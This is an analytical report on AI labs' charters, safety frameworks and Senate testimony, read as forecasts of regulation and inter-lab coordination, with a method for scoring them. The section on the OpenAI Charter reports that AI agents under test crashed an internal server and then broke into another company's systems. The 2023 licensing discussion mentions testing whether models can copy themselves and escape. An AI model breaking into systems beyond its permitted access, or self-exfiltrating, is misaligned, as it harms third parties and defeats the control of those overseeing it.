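# AI labs' assumptions about future regulation and coordination, and how well they have held up

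## How a company policy can contain a forecast, and how to check it

Companies that build advanced AI publish policies, charters and promises about how they will keep their systems safe, and many of these depend on what governments or competitors do later. Suppose a company promises to keep a set of safeguards in place until regulation arrives. This makes sense as a stopgap, because the company accepts a burden for a while and then a law imposes it on everyone. If no law comes, the company is left with an open-ended obligation that it wrote as temporary, and rivals who promised nothing have had years to pull ahead. The promise works only if regulation arrives, so a company that makes it is betting that regulation will come. AI companies made this bet in their White House commitments of July 2023. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, which reprints those commitments, has a clause keeping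 them in effect until regulations on "substantially the same issues come into force".

A bet of this kind is an *embedded forecast*, a prediction about external action that a policy or statement expresses or relies on. External action means anything the policy depends on but the company does not control, such as laws, treaties, industry agreements and rivals' conduct.

### Labs, safety frameworks and if-then commitments

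A *lab* is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These few companies compete, so a safeguard that slows one down helps the others. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argues that, over the long run, nobody should expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Any given capability also gets cheaper to build, which brings in more developers and makes it less likely that all of them follow the same practices. A lab that wants its safeguards to last therefore has a reason to seek help from governments or competitors.

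A *safety framework* is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The first appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish one. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced one, and noted that many of the measures in them are voluntary. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best scored 34% and the median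 was 18%. The frameworks also use loose phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for decisions as large as a pause in development, which makes it hard for an outsider to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

Many frameworks rely on *if-then commitments*, promises of the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them a key part of the frameworks. A worked example from the Carnegie Endowment concerns a model that could coach a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Once a model reaches that capability threshold, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy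 nor store the model until it can, which probably means pausing development as the threshold comes near. Such commitments are attractive because people who disagree about when, or whether, the danger will come can agree to the same one.

### Four forms of embedded forecast

The plainest kind of forecast in a company policy is a stated prediction. For example, a hypothetical policy might read, "We expect Congress to pass a licensing law for advanced AI by the end of 2027." On the first day of 2028, anyone could check whether Congress had passed such a law.

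A policy can also express a forecast as a condition, such as "If a rival releases a comparable model without these safeguards, we may drop ours." Here the lab treats such a release as likely enough to plan for, without predicting that it will happen. Clauses that let a lab relax its safeguards when competitors advance without them are known as escape clauses.

A forecast is harder to spot when a policy depends on it without stating it. For example, a lab might say, "We will pay for outside testing of our models until the law requires it of everyone." This promise about the lab's own budget also assumes that such a law will pass. A reader can find this kind of premise by imagining that the external action never happens and checking whether the policy would still work. This one wouldn't, or at least not for long, because the lab would be paying alone indefinitely.

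The last form is a hope stated as a goal, such as "We are working toward a world in which the leading developers slow down together when the risks call for it." A lab can sincerely hold a goal that it expects to miss, so this form is the weakest evidence of what the lab believed. It becomes a forecast when the lab acts in a way that makes sense only if the goal is within reach, such as delaying a safeguard until the other developers do the same.

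These sentences also forecast different things, some easier to check than others. Forecasts of government action are the easiest, because a law has a text and a date. Forecasts of coordination between labs are harder, because labs may not keep the agreements they sign. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which AI companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing their models against theft. A lab may forecast what competitors will do without any agreement, but much of that happens in private, so the lab might be unable to confirm the forecast even afterwards.

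### Why these forecasts are hard to score

Labs rarely attach a probability or a date to what they expect of others. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, had the same problem when looking for the track record of old long-range forecasts. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is nearly impossible to check, because its makers never said how accurate "reliable" was. AI policies use similarly vague words, such as "comparable" and "meaningful". A forecast can be vague even when it mentions a date. Carnegie Endowment's primer estimated that if-then practices might be mature enough for formal standards, and so for regulation, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", and it is difficult to see what would make that estimate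 false.

A forecast is just as hard to check when it gives no confidence level. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a good result if the forecaster claimed 50% confidence in each and a bad one if the claim was 90%. Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numbers. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what numbers the writers meant by terms such as "likely" and "very unlikely". When readers saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. The overlap rose to 66% when the numbers were printed in brackets beside the words. Professionals have trouble with these words too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a chance of 50% or less.

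Advocacy can use the same words as a prediction, but its aim is to change the future rather than to be right about it. A lab executive who says "regulation is coming" may believe it or may be trying to get legislators to act, and quite possibly both. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that affect their own outcomes, likewise separates the need for accuracy from the wish to steer events. Pessimism can also serve as advocacy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that in the United States, talk of an AI arms race with China works as a political tool for limiting regulation, as well as a description of the world. Failing to get a law passed doesn't mean a campaigner made a wrong prediction, so advocacy should count as a forecast only where the speaker also claims to expect the outcome or builds a policy that depends on it.

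A public statement can also change the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued against economic forecasting in 1928 because a forecast with enough authority moves the economy it describes. Economists in the 1950s partly answered this objection. They wrote the outcome as a function of the published prediction, y = R(ŷ), with both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, R(ŷ) = ŷ for at least one prediction, and that prediction comes true even after everyone has read it.

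There may be no correct forecast if the response to it is abrupt rather than gradual, and governments often either act or don't. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a stylised case from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a surge is above one half, and distancing always prevents the surge. A forecast above one half therefore prevents the surge, while a lower one lets it happen, so no forecast is correct. A lab's confident prediction of strict regulation could similarly defeat itself if it leads legislators to relax or opponents to organise. Statements about rivals can instead be self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to once the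 story of a race takes hold. If a lab says "our competitors will not slow down" and they don't, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the lab was perceptive or helped to bring it about.

Boeken and colleagues offer conditional forecasts as a remedy. "Without distancing, a surge; with distancing, none" is correct whatever officials decide, but only the half whose condition occurs can be tested. Every trigger clause in a safety framework has the same problem. If no rival releases a model without safeguards, nobody learns whether the lab would have dropped its own or whether doing so would have been wise, so the clause has neither succeeded nor failed.

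### Rules for a verdict

To check a forecast, a reviewer needs to record what the lab expected, by when and how confidently, and to decide from the original text what would count as fulfilment before looking at the outcome. The reviewer then judges separately whether the predicted development happened, when, and in how strong a form. A single "right" or "wrong" would hide the common case in which it happens late and in weaker form. The example below uses an invented forecast and an invented outcome.

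| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| What the lab expected | A national law requiring outside audits of the most capable models |
| By when | End of 2025 ("within two years", written in December 2023) |
| How confidently | "Likely", read as 0.7 |
| What counts as fulfilled | A law in force that makes audits compulsory; a bill or a voluntary audit does not count |
| Did it happen? | In part: a law requires labs to publish their own test results |
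| When? | June 2026, about six months late |
| How strongly? | Weaker than expected: no outside audits |

The cut-off is early December 2026. A forecast with a later deadline stays open, and so does one with no deadline, though the years that have passed are still some evidence about the latter. A condition whose trigger never occurred is recorded as untriggered and left out of any average. Forecasts are judged by the wording in force at the time, because labs keep revising their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone since September 2023.

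When a text expresses its confidence only in words, someone has to infer a probability. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) describes a procedure for this and tests it on 237 predicted events from 14 political forecasts. Several readers estimated the probability that each document conveyed for each event, setting aside their own beliefs, while separate raters who had not seen the documents judged what had happened. Separating the two tasks guards against hindsight bias, which can lead forecasters to remember "a fair chance" as a high probability if the event occurred and a low one if it didn't. The readers agreed reasonably well, though one reader's estimates averaged 0.71 across the events and another's averaged 0.62. Inferred probabilities are therefore rough and should be labeled as inferred.

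### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is how closely the probabilities in forecasts match how often the events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance, about 80% happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time, so they were overconfident.

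The same paper introduced what is now called the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a lab gives two events a probability of 0.8 each, and one happens while the other does not. The first adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, the second (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, and the average is 0.34. Saying 0.5 both times would have earned 0.25, so the lab did worse than someone who claimed to know nothing. (Brier's original version also counts the gap for the event not happening, which doubles every score; on that scale the result is 0.68.)

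Two forecasts provide very little evidence about calibration, though. If both events really had a 0.8 chance and were independent, exactly one of them would fail 32% of the time. The score also depends on the probabilities inferred from the wording. Lehner and colleagues cite a study in which readings of "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. If a "likely" event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.09 at the bottom of that range and 0.64 at the top. Coding outcomes as 0 or 1 also loses detail. The audit law in the table would count as 0 because it missed both the forecast's terms and its date, and only the separate verdicts record that a law did pass. A good score doesn't prove skill either, because a forecaster can pick easy questions, such as whether some government will regulate AI in some way.

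The score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. In that case, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 and reports 0.8 can expect a score of 0.16, and reporting 1 instead worsens the expected score to 0.20. Boeken and colleagues prove that once forecasts influence outcomes, the standard scoring rules no longer reliably reward the correct forecast. A lab that lobbies for or against a law can improve its score by bringing about the outcome it forecast.

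## Early expectations of cooperation: the OpenAI Charter and DeepMind, 2016 to 2019

AI labs made predictions about one another years before any had a safety framework. In 2016 the largest AI companies expected to develop good practices together. In 2018 OpenAI promised to help a rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence first. The head of DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, imagined researchers slowing down and working together as the technology neared its most dangerous stage.

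### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. In their press release (reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices*, 2016), they promised to advance public understanding of AI and "formulate best practices". The first co-chairs were Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft (Conn, 2016). According to Fortune (2016), the founders planned to fill the rest of the board with people from universities and nonprofits. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) said he hoped to break down barriers between the companies' research teams and build "new models of open collaboration and accountability".

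The founders expected competitors to talk openly and agree on how to behave. This required little of anyone, because their announcements contained no promise to slow down, share a model or accept a penalty. The forecast came true in a weak form, in that competitors did talk. By 2019 the Partnership was running a project with OpenAI on when to publish risky research, and Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had used one of its committees to help design a contest for detecting deepfakes (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). There is less evidence of accountability. The labs' safety frameworks came years later, through one company's policy and a government summit.

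### What OpenAI's founders expected of Google

OpenAI did not help found the Partnership. Emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that its founders started it in 2015 largely because they distrusted Google, one of the Partnership's founding companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders, wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. They added that the company structure Musk wanted would give him the same power.

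OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's founders privately expected Google to pursue AGI and didn't trust it to share control. They were right that Google would keep going. Google did not end up alone in the lead, but the founders had set up OpenAI to prevent that, so the outcome doesn't count against their forecast. But adding a competitor also made a race more likely.

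Musk made one of the few numerical forecasts from this period. In December 2018 he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant next to DeepMind and Google at 0%, "not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI the following July was arguably such a change, so nobody can tell whether the forecast was right.

### The Charter's warning and its promise

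OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, and it is still on the company's website. In it, OpenAI says it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI. It also warns about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

This worry has no probability attached, but it does include a claim about timing. If the dangerous race comes late, labs can compete for years beforehand and still have time to be careful. Competition did arrive. OpenAI didn't define "adequate" precautions, but an incident at the company in 2026 suggests that competition did not leave enough time for them. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, AI agents that OpenAI was testing crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company patched the server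 and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The episode fits the warning, although it doesn't prove that competition caused the haste.

The Charter's best-known promise, which follows from the warning, is that OpenAI will stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

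For this to work, at least one rival has to count as value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the Charter contains no test for either. OpenAI has to be able to tell how close that rival is to AGI when the rival has strong reasons to keep its progress secret. The rival also has to want the help, and OpenAI's investors have to allow it. This last condition became harder to meet within about a year.

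In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's investment, its research leader Dario Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving this clause at the top. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman denied at the time that the provision existed, and has since said he doesn't remember the exchange. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in *The New Yorker* in April 2026, in passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Tech Brew also reports the clause's top ranking, from Amodei's notes. OpenAI could still have lent a rival its researchers or its safety work, but an investor could now block a merger, the fullest kind of assistance. Amodei left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, now one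 of the rivals to which the clause might apply.

Another clause works against this one. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This assumes that other developers and governments pay little attention to a lab that has fallen behind. The assumption is plausible but untested, because OpenAI has stayed close to the front. A lab that believes it must lead also has a strong reason not to conclude that another developer is ahead.

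### Has the trigger been met?

The suggested trigger includes a probability and a two-year period, but the Charter doesn't specify who estimates the probability. The promise also applies only if the rival comes close to building AGI "before we do". If OpenAI's leaders gave a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and themselves a 70% chance, the rival would be over the threshold, but OpenAI could still reasonably argue that the promise didn't apply.

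Farrow and Marantz are among those who have suggested that the time has come. They cited a June 2025 blog post in which Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", meaning the rapid climb towards superhuman AI. By the Charter's terms, they wrote, this was "arguably the moment when OpenAI might stop competing". But Altman's post is evidence about the field as a whole, not about any particular rival. More recently, according to Not For Private Gain, Altman has predicted that OpenAI will have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, OpenAI's nearest competitors are very probably within two years of AGI too. On his own view, then, the probability half of the trigger looks satisfied, but the other half doesn't, because he expects OpenAI to reach AGI at least as soon as anyone else.

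OpenAI has also lost a formal way to decide what counts as AGI. Its contract with Microsoft defined AGI and set out a process for determining whether someone had achieved it. In April 2026 the two companies made OpenAI's revenue-share payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison (2026) interpreted as ending that arrangement.

OpenAI's public replies have been indirect. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI cited the clause as evidence that its incentives were sound, and described it as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety" instead of racing them. Altman (2026) left the promise out of a new list, *Our principles*. He did not withdraw the Charter, so Euronews (2026) went beyond the evidence in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to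 approve its restructuring, also require the company to keep publishing the Charter. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found "little public indication" of how OpenAI regards the obligation to step aside, and asked the company to explain in its first annual report how it would carry it out.

The clearest sign of OpenAI's current thinking came on 30 November 2026, when Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Altman made much the same case to Musk about Google in 2015, and it is an argument for continuing to compete. An untriggered clause would normally get no verdict, and whether the Charter's clause has been triggered is disputed. But we can judge its premise that OpenAI would be willing and able to step aside when the time came, and little that OpenAI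 has done since 2018 supports it.

### Publishing less, and the test of GPT-2

OpenAI published most of its research at the time, but in the Charter it also predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important.

OpenAI acted on the Charter's prediction within a year. In February 2019, *Better language models and their implications* quoted the prediction and announced that the company would release only a much smaller version of GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam and to impersonate others. The company then released larger versions in stages,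 which makes the episode a small test of whether other developers would hold back too.

| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million; larger versions to selected partners | Hugging Face and a University of Washington team withheld their largest models |
| August | 774 million | Two Brown University students published a replication; Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters |
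| September | | Salesforce released all versions of a rival language model |
| November | The full 1.5 billion | |

OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result, but it expected its approach to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to talk. That is roughly what happened. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and no one had publicly released a full-size version. The company concluded that "coordination is difficult, but possible." Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a replication but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

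The restraint lasted about six months. The Brown students published their model in August, partly to show that it was feasible, and neither had a background in language modeling, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. In September, Salesforce researchers released every version of their own model in *CTRL* (2019) because they considered openness and replicability central to science. They had weighed the same concerns but decided differently. They had tried to foresee malicious uses, and they published a code of conduct and questions drawn from the Partnership on AI's drafts. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and it published the full GPT-2 mainly to complete the experiment.

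OpenAI also predicted that AI researchers would eventually have to deal with publication norms. Researchers did discuss these norms, and a few changed their practice. The startup AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that was no larger than those already public. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, mentions a conference that rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advisers reviewed them. But no common rule emerged. In *Pretrained AI Models* (2019), Salesforce researchers argued that the habits of model developers made self-regulation inadequate. Staged release also had drawbacks. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) describes a doctor at Imperial College London who needed only 24 hours to adapt GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts, and who could have done so much earlier if OpenAI had released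 the full model at the start. Outside researchers also found it harder to evaluate a model they couldn't obtain.

OpenAI recommended that governments begin or expand systematic monitoring of AI's capabilities and effects, but it did not predict that they would. The company testified in Congress in June 2019, but governments were slow to set up such monitoring. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, one of the first public bodies for testing advanced models, in November 2023.

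The feared misuse largely did not appear. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no sign that they had the skill or plans to carry it out. They could not rule out activity by governments or sophisticated criminals. Altman now calls the worry "misplaced", but credits it with leading OpenAI to release its systems gradually so that society can adapt.

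The most awkward finding for the Charter is how little the labs knew about one another. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI wasn't sure whether other labs would develop something similar, or how quickly. Afterwards it was "largely unable" to find out how far replication efforts had got, and it often didn't know whom to approach at another organisation. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that labs build better channels of communication. If OpenAI could not tell whether others had copied a model it had already described, it would struggle to judge whether a secretive rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI.

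The Charter's prediction that OpenAI would publish less came true. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape as well as safety, whereas the Charter had named only safety and security. The prediction was an easy one, because OpenAI controlled the result and its founders had already discussed it. In January 2016 Sutskever had written to the others that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer, and Musk had agreed. The correct prediction therefore isn't much evidence that OpenAI could predict what anyone else would do.

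### DeepMind's hope of a pause near the end

Hassabis described a similar but less formal hope on DeepMind's podcast in March 2022. He told the mathematician Hannah Fry that he had always imagined a pause as AI systems approached a "gray zone" of danger. Researchers would stop pushing performance, analyse the systems in minute detail and perhaps prove mathematically what their limits were. He wanted the world's best minds, such as the mathematician Terence Tao, to join in, and called the idea "Avengers assembled", after the film superheroes who team up in a crisis.

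OpenAI promised to join whoever was ahead, whereas Hassabis pictured the leaders stopping. Stopping is easier for a lab with a long lead, because it can pause for a year and still be first. A lab without one needs its competitors to pause as well, and they all have to recognise the gray zone at about the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months after the podcast, and any lead DeepMind had was soon much harder to see.

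Hassabis has since put more weight on institutions. In 2025 he called for an international AGI research effort modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and a body to monitor risky projects as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. In September 2026 he endorsed pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Altman had moved closer to this position in April 2026, when he said he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

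Neither man gave a date, so the forecast could still come true. By December 2026 the leading labs had not paused their work to pool their researchers, even though Altman was predicting AGI within weeks.

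## The 2023 proposals for a licensing agency and an international regulator

Before 2023, the labs mostly made forecasts about one another. After ChatGPT made AI a political subject, their leaders turned to governments. Between May and July 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic each asked the US Senate for compulsory testing of advanced models, and OpenAI also proposed an international inspectorate. By the spring of 2025, both the US government and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had moved away from such regulation. Part of what the two executives had asked for was revived in 2026.

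### Altman's request for a licensing agency

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman first proposes a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He would also set tests that a model must pass before deployment, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and require audits by independent experts.

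The idea was popular at the hearing. Pillsbury, a law firm, counted Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among the supporters of a federal AI agency. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another witness, wanted a cabinet-level organisation and a safety review like the one for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed, arguing that existing agencies should regulate particular uses of AI and that building a new one could delay action on risks already present.

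Nearly everything Altman said about licensing was a request. At the hearing he said the government "might consider" it. His slightly firmer written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) says the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements". He didn't say in either that Congress would create the agency. He commented on timing only once, after Senator Mazie Hirono said she couldn't imagine a workable scheme. He replied that he wanted licences for the approach to AGI, not for the models of 2023, and that "this may take a long time, I'm not sure".

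The senators were more willing to predict what Congress would do, and they were pessimistic. Dick Durbin said the Senate was built to slow things down. Chris Coons said Congress had failed to pass a data privacy law even though industry had asked for one. That close precedent should have made anyone less confident that a request from industry would produce a statute. Fortune (2023) also reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules.

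### An inspector and a speed limit

Six days after the hearing, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about systems far more capable than AGI. *Governance of superintelligence* said "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA", the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would be overseen by an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. Tracking computing power and energy use would help the authority find these projects. Below the threshold, companies and open-source developers would not need a licence or audit.

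The three also wanted the leading projects to coordinate, and suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year, with backing from the new authority. Such a limit would require a way to measure yearly growth in capability, which they didn't provide.

The post's claim that the world is "likely to eventually need" an inspectorate could be true even if none is ever created. Its only dated claim is that it is "conceivable" that AI will exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and almost no outcome would prove that false. Altman's boldest claim was that a global regulator was feasible. He admitted to the Senate that the idea sounded naive, but argued that American power over the chip supply chain and the companies made it workable.

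The post argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, "so we have to get it right". It said that getting it right required, among other things, coordination among the leading projects. A lab that keeps building for these reasons is implicitly forecasting that governments or rivals will supply that coordination in time.

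### Amodei's warning about the next two to three years

Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, appeared before the same subcommittee on 25 July. Unlike Altman, he said when he expected a danger to arrive. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) multiplied three trends. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together these trends imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 180 to 8,000 times over three years. Amodei therefore urged senators to write rules for the AI that would exist in two or three years.

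Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Models at the time could supply some of the steps that are hard to find in textbooks, but unreliably. Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026, models would supply all of these steps "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

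The forecast is better than most in this field because it has a date, but it lacks a probability and includes a condition. In June 2026, after a new Anthropic model had shown how well AI could find and exploit software flaws, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the cyber risk was real and that biological risks "may soon follow". By his account, the biological danger, which he had put first, was slightly behind the forecast, while cyber misuse, which he had also listed, arrived within the period it covered. The biological forecast is hard to score beyond that because developers added guardrails, so its condition never fully held.

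His requests were as demanding as Altman's. He wanted Congress to require safety tests for all new models and set standards they would have to meet before release, and he suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, as overseer. He warned that such rules might slow AI development substantially, but said this might be necessary. He didn't predict that Congress would agree. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes one senator at the hearing asking, "Will the Senate actually act?"

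### What governments did by early 2025

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, the first federal response, on 30 October 2023. Its first principle included "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. The order required developers of the very largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. It did not set a minimum safety standard or create a licence, so a company that reported alarming results could still release the model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

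In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led both hearings, published a framework under which an independent body would license advanced models. Congress had not enacted it or any other AI licensing law by December 2026. In the meantime, several states and the European Union passed AI laws, mostly to require disclosure and risk management.

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after the 2023 hearings. The American institute went to NIST, as Amodei had suggested, but it tested models only when companies agreed. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from the names. The British body became the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This was a retreat in tone, but testing continued. According to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits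 Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, CAISI still examines models for cyber and biological risks, and companies still have no legal duty to submit them.

Governments made even less progress toward the international inspector that OpenAI had proposed. The first global summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and China and the United States both signed its declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Later summits met in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The first summit had "safety" in its title, while the Paris summit had "action" and the New Delhi summit had "impact". The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement in Paris.

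None of the summits created a body with inspection powers. Bletchley's most lasting product was probably the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises the evidence for governments. This outcome was closer to what Coons suggested at Altman's hearing than to what Altman proposed. Coons had suggested learning from the UN's climate panel, which gives countries a shared scientific baseline even when they disagree about what to do.

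American officials had begun to stress national advantage before Trump returned to office. Kamala Harris, who represented the United States at the Bletchley summit, wrote in January 2025 that the vision she had presented there required the country to remain the global leader on AI. She was commenting on an order to build AI data centres (Harris 2025, *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*).

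### Altman's change of position

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. This time he opposed requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. Fortune (2025) reports that he still wanted "sensible regulation", but only if it "does not slow us down". He cited competition, saying that America was ahead and should keep doing what had worked and avoid a silly mistake. Fortune's reporter called the testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier.

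On a charitable reading, Altman's opposition to licences in 2025 was consistent with his earlier support for them, because he had told Hirono in 2023 that they were for systems approaching AGI, and the 2025 models were weaker than that. But a month after this second hearing, he published the blog post saying that "the takeoff has started". If he believed that, he had argued against a licensing agency's main power just as the period for which he had wanted the agency was beginning.

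Critics tend to attribute Altman's positions in both 2023 and 2025 to self-interest. David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it plays up AI's dangers to win rules that only the largest companies can easily meet (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). The same charge fits Altman's 2023 licensing plan, although that plan exempted developers below the threshold. The charge explains his later opposition to licensing less well, since a company that wanted licences to keep rivals out would be unlikely to campaign against them. A simpler explanation is that the politics had changed. Senators from both parties were inviting him to ask for an agency in 2023, whereas in 2025 the White House was dismantling what little regulation there was.

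Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of Altman's reversal was a change of belief. The answer matters less than it seems to for judging forecasts, because Altman hadn't predicted a licensing law. But his reversal does undermine the assumption that OpenAI would keep asking for one.

### Federal testing returns in 2026

The administration returned to testing in stages. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers for early access to their models, according to EY. Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the abandoned draft as a plan for 90 days of mandatory testing, though accounts differ on whether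 it was mandatory.

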